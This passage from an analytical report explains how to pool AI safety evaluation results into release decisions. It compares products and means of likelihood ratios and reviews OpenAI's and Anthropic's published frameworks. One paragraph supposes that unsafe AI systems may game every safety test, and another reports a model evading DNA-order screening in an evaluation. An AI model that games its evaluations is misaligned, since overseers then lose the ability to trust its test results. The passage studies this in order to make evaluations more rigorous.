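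Wrongly multiplying the ratios usually leads to a different loss than wrongly averaging them. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe, L is 40, and each system takes three evaluations. Safe systems pass each evaluation 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, so each pass has a ratio of 0.25. A reviewer who multiplies releases every system that passes all three, because the combined ratio is 0.25³, or about 0.016. A reviewer who uses either mean releases none, because the combined ratio after three passes is still 0.25. The table shows the average loss per system, where a needless delay counts as 1.

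| Rule | Evaluations are independent | Evaluations are copies of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 1.76 |
| Either mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Using a mean instead of multiplying raises the loss per system by 0.35 if the evaluations are independent, while multiplying raises it by 0.96 if they are copies. A reviewer who had to choose one rule in advance should multiply only if the chance that the evaluations are copies is below about 26%. The case for a cautious rule also depends on L. If L were 10, the rules would give the same loss for copies, because all of them would lead to the release of a system that passed, and multiplying would still give a lower loss for independent evaluations.

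### Which number to compare with the geometric mean

Comparing the geometric mean of n ratios with the nth root of τ is the same test as comparing their product with τ:

geometric mean ≤ τ^(1/n) exactly when product ≤ τ

At L = 40, the cube root of τ is 0.46. The geometric mean, 0.317, is below this, so the system passes, as it does with the product.

Comparing the geometric mean with τ itself is a much harder test when τ is below 1. With three evaluations and a τ of 0.1, the product would have to be 0.001 or less. The evaluations would have to supply an average of 3.3 bits of evidence each, although 3.3 bits in total is enough if they are independent. Ten evaluations would have to supply 33 bits in total. This test is right for evaluations that are copies of one another, because their weights of evidence shouldn't add up, but for independent evaluations it raises the standard of proof with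 each one added.

If τ is above 1, the geometric mean is the more lenient rule. Suppose L is 2, so that τ is 2 for the same reviewer, and three independent evaluations each give a ratio of 1.8. Their geometric mean is 1.8, which is below τ and would allow release. Their product is 5.8, which raises the probability that the system is unsafe to 59%, far above the 33% limit set by L. The geometric mean misses this increase because it stays at 1.8 however many evaluations give that ratio.

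### How many favourable results are enough

Suppose τ is 0.01, which corresponds to an L of 100 from even prior odds, and every evaluation gives a ratio of 0.5. If the evaluations are independent, the product is 0.016 after six and 0.008 after seven, so seven are enough. The next table shows how many the reviewer would need under the discount formula if the evaluations' errors are correlated.

| Correlation ρ | Evaluations needed | Pooled ratio with unlimited evaluations |
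|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.001 |
| 0.14 | 82 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | No number is enough | 0.03 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 0.5 |

As the correlation between evaluations increases, the number needed to justify the release rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Above a correlation of about 0.15, no number of additional evaluations of the same kind is enough, and a developer would do better to look for the source of the shared error. Under the geometric or arithmetic mean, the pooled ratio stays at 0.5 however many evaluations there are.

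If g, the probability that an unsafe system games every test, is larger than τ, no number of passes is enough to justify a release. When g is 0.1 and the prior odds are 0.25, passes can justify a release only if L is below 1/(0.25 × 0.1), or 40. For less severe harms, gaming only increases the number of passes needed. At L = 10, if unsafe systems that don't game the tests fail 1% of them, the reviewer needs 110 passes instead of the 92 that would be enough without gaming.

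For a single benchmark, Kaur calculates how many clean answers are needed to meet a τ of 0.01 if a safe system gives harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one. The last column shows how many are needed to keep false certification below 5%.

| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Clean answers for τ = 0.01 | Clean answers for false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 2,995 |
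| 0.01% | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so it could meet this τ only for the most common harm in the table. The number of prompts in the last row exceeds 100,000, which Kaur treats as the feasible limit. For rare harms, Kaur recommends looking for other evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark. Three failed attacks by the discriminating red-team campaign described earlier would be enough.

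The two columns differ because a limit on false certification does not depend on how often safe systems pass. At a harm rate of 1%, an unsafe system gives 299 clean answers just under 5% of the time. A safe system does so only 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.22. A developer could therefore meet a 5% limit on false certification and still fall far short of the evidence needed for an L of 100.

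A reviewer shouldn't compare a mean of independent results with τ, because the verdict would then depend on how the same prompts and answers are divided into benchmarks. If the 915 independent prompts are split into three benchmarks of 305, each has a ratio of about 0.215. The product is still just under 0.01, so the system passes, but both means are about 0.215, so it would fail under either of them.

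### When the rules agree

If L is 1, an unsafe release costs no more than a needless delay, and the reviewer should release whichever systems are more likely to be safe than unsafe. With two reported probabilities, p1 and p2, the choice of pooling rule then makes no difference, because all three rules give answers on the same side of 1/2. The proof by Tammet and colleagues is short. The average is above 1/2 exactly when p1 + p2 > 1. Multiplying the odds gives a probability above 1/2 exactly when

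p1 × p2 > (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Expanding the right-hand side reduces this to p1 + p2 > 1 as well. The geometric pool compares the square roots of the same two products, and taking square roots doesn't change which is larger.

With three reports, averaging can lead to a different decision from the other two rules. Suppose three sources give probabilities of 99%, 30% and 15% that a system is unsafe. Their average is 48%, so a reviewer with an L of 1 would release the system. The odds are 99, 0.43 and 0.18, and their product is 7.5, which gives a probability of 88%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 66%. The reviewer would therefore not release the system under either of these rules, which always agree with each other at this threshold, however many reports there are.

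The result also doesn't cover the arithmetic mean of likelihood ratios, even for two evaluations. Ratios of 0.5 and 1.6 have a product of 0.8 and a geometric mean of 0.89, but an arithmetic mean of 1.05. If τ is 1, only the arithmetic mean would lead the reviewer to delay.

An L of 1 would be unusual for a serious harm, and the rules disagree more when the losses are unequal. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that receives two reports about whether an answer is faulty, then either releases the answer or sends it to a human. The loss from human review is a fraction c of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, so review is worthwhile when the pooled probability of a fault is above c. If c is 0.2, an unnecessary review loses 0.2 and a necessary one saves 0.8, so L is 4.

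Suppose both reports put the probability of a fault at 30%, the prior probability is 50%, the evidence is independent, and c is 0.2. Averaging and geometric pooling both give 30%, which is above c, so the answer goes to review. Multiplying the odds gives the correct probability, about 16%, which is below c, so the system should release the answer.

Tammet and colleagues measured the average loss per answer beyond that of someone who knew the outcomes. With independent evidence, multiplying gave the lowest loss at all five values of c tested, from 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging and geometric pooling matched it to four decimal places when c was 0.5, but gave higher losses when c was 0.2 or 0.8. In their example with c at 0.2, the loss was 0.182, about 10% above the minimum of 0.165. In simulations of the "Cambridge" question, where only one of two readings applied, averaging gave the lowest loss, and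 multiplying gave a higher loss when c was 0.2 or 0.8.

The 10% increase is much smaller than the factors of twenty in the running example because the simulation averages over many answers, and for most of them every rule leads to the same action. A wrong pooled probability changes the action only when it and the correct probability are on opposite sides of c.

A rule's loss in the earlier betting game is the sum of its extra expenses at every threshold c, each weighted by 1/[c(1 − c)], apart from a constant that converts the units to bits. For averaging with independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues calculated the loss both ways and got 0.0891 bits per round each time. The weight is about 25 times larger at a c of 1% than at 50%, whereas the Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic penalties in the Metaculus comparison are therefore more relevant than the Brier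 scores for harms with an L near 100.

### How laboratories reach a verdict

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. For automated evaluations, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached that level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, receives the results. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the dangerous level. It can also decide that the model has reached that level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

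The framework gives no formula for combining the results. The determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the evaluation methods were. A good reason not to make the thresholds binding is that requiring a system to pass every evaluation could hold up most safe systems. If 80% of safe systems pass each of ten independent evaluations, only 11% pass all ten. The group can also use judgement to account for unmeasured overlap between evaluations. But without a stated rule, outsiders can't tell whether the group counted shared evidence twice or how much evidence it required.

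Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows how judgement can outweigh benchmark results. One of the company's thresholds, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic ran two related automated evaluations. In one, models designed RNA sequences and predicted their properties, and Opus 5's average performance was above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. In the other, models predicted which altered virus shells would assemble, and Opus 5 beat a specialised protein model. Opus 5 therefore exceeded a benchmark of "notable capability" in both.

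Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was below CB-2, citing additional evidence that it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. In one experiment, a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first try and none on its second, and it often got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale.

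The conclusion is reasonable if the benchmarks are, as Anthropic describes them, necessary but insufficient signs of the capability. Every model above the threshold would then exceed them, but so would some models below it. For illustration, suppose that half of the models below the threshold exceed each benchmark, so that exceeding one has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that 10% of models above the threshold and 80% of those below it would get a result as poor as the one in the protein experiment, which gives that result a likelihood ratio of 0.125.

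The product of the three ratios is 0.5, their geometric mean is 0.79 and their arithmetic mean is 1.4. If the two benchmarks duplicate each other, only one should count, and the correct ratio is 2 × 0.125, or 0.25. Only the arithmetic mean is above 1, so only it would make the results evidence that Opus 5 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic doesn't give the probabilities needed to calculate such ratios, so a reader can't work out how much weight the protein experiment carried.

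Results were mixed for the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons. Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. On a test of evading the safety screening of DNA orders, it succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, when all ten were needed to raise even a low level of concern. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, treated it as though it had, and applied the corresponding safeguards. A very low τ would have led to the same decision.

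*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that guidance on using the results of risk analyses in safety cases is still underdeveloped. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for how far readers can trust an audit's findings. Each level describes the auditors' access and how much they accept without checking, so it can't replace a likelihood ratio.

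Explicit formulas are easier to find in public scorecards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' written policies. Its score for deployment safeguards is a 60/40 weighted average of two criteria, or a third score, for outside verification, if that is higher. These grades don't estimate the probability that a model is unsafe.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, using four altered versions of each item and one simulated deployment. Readers can average all the scores or count only the lowest score for each item. Switching from the average to the lowest score cuts the models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points and can change their ranking.

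Some of that drop could come from chance. If a model answers safely 90% of the time and its failures are random, all five of its answers to an item will be safe only 59% of the time. Its score would fall by 31 points even if it had no particular weakness to the altered versions. The index also has no decision threshold, so a lower score doesn't by itself imply that a company should delay a model.

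Kaur proposes that laboratories publish τ for each category of harm, the L and prior odds used to derive it, and the likelihood ratio that each evaluation achieved. Kaur expects this to require mostly reporting and little new measurement, which seems optimistic because it is hard to measure how often a test flags a safe system. The proposed template has a field for correlation among the prompts within an evaluation, but none for overlap between evaluations, so readers of a fully completed template could still be unable to choose between 0.032 and 0.633.
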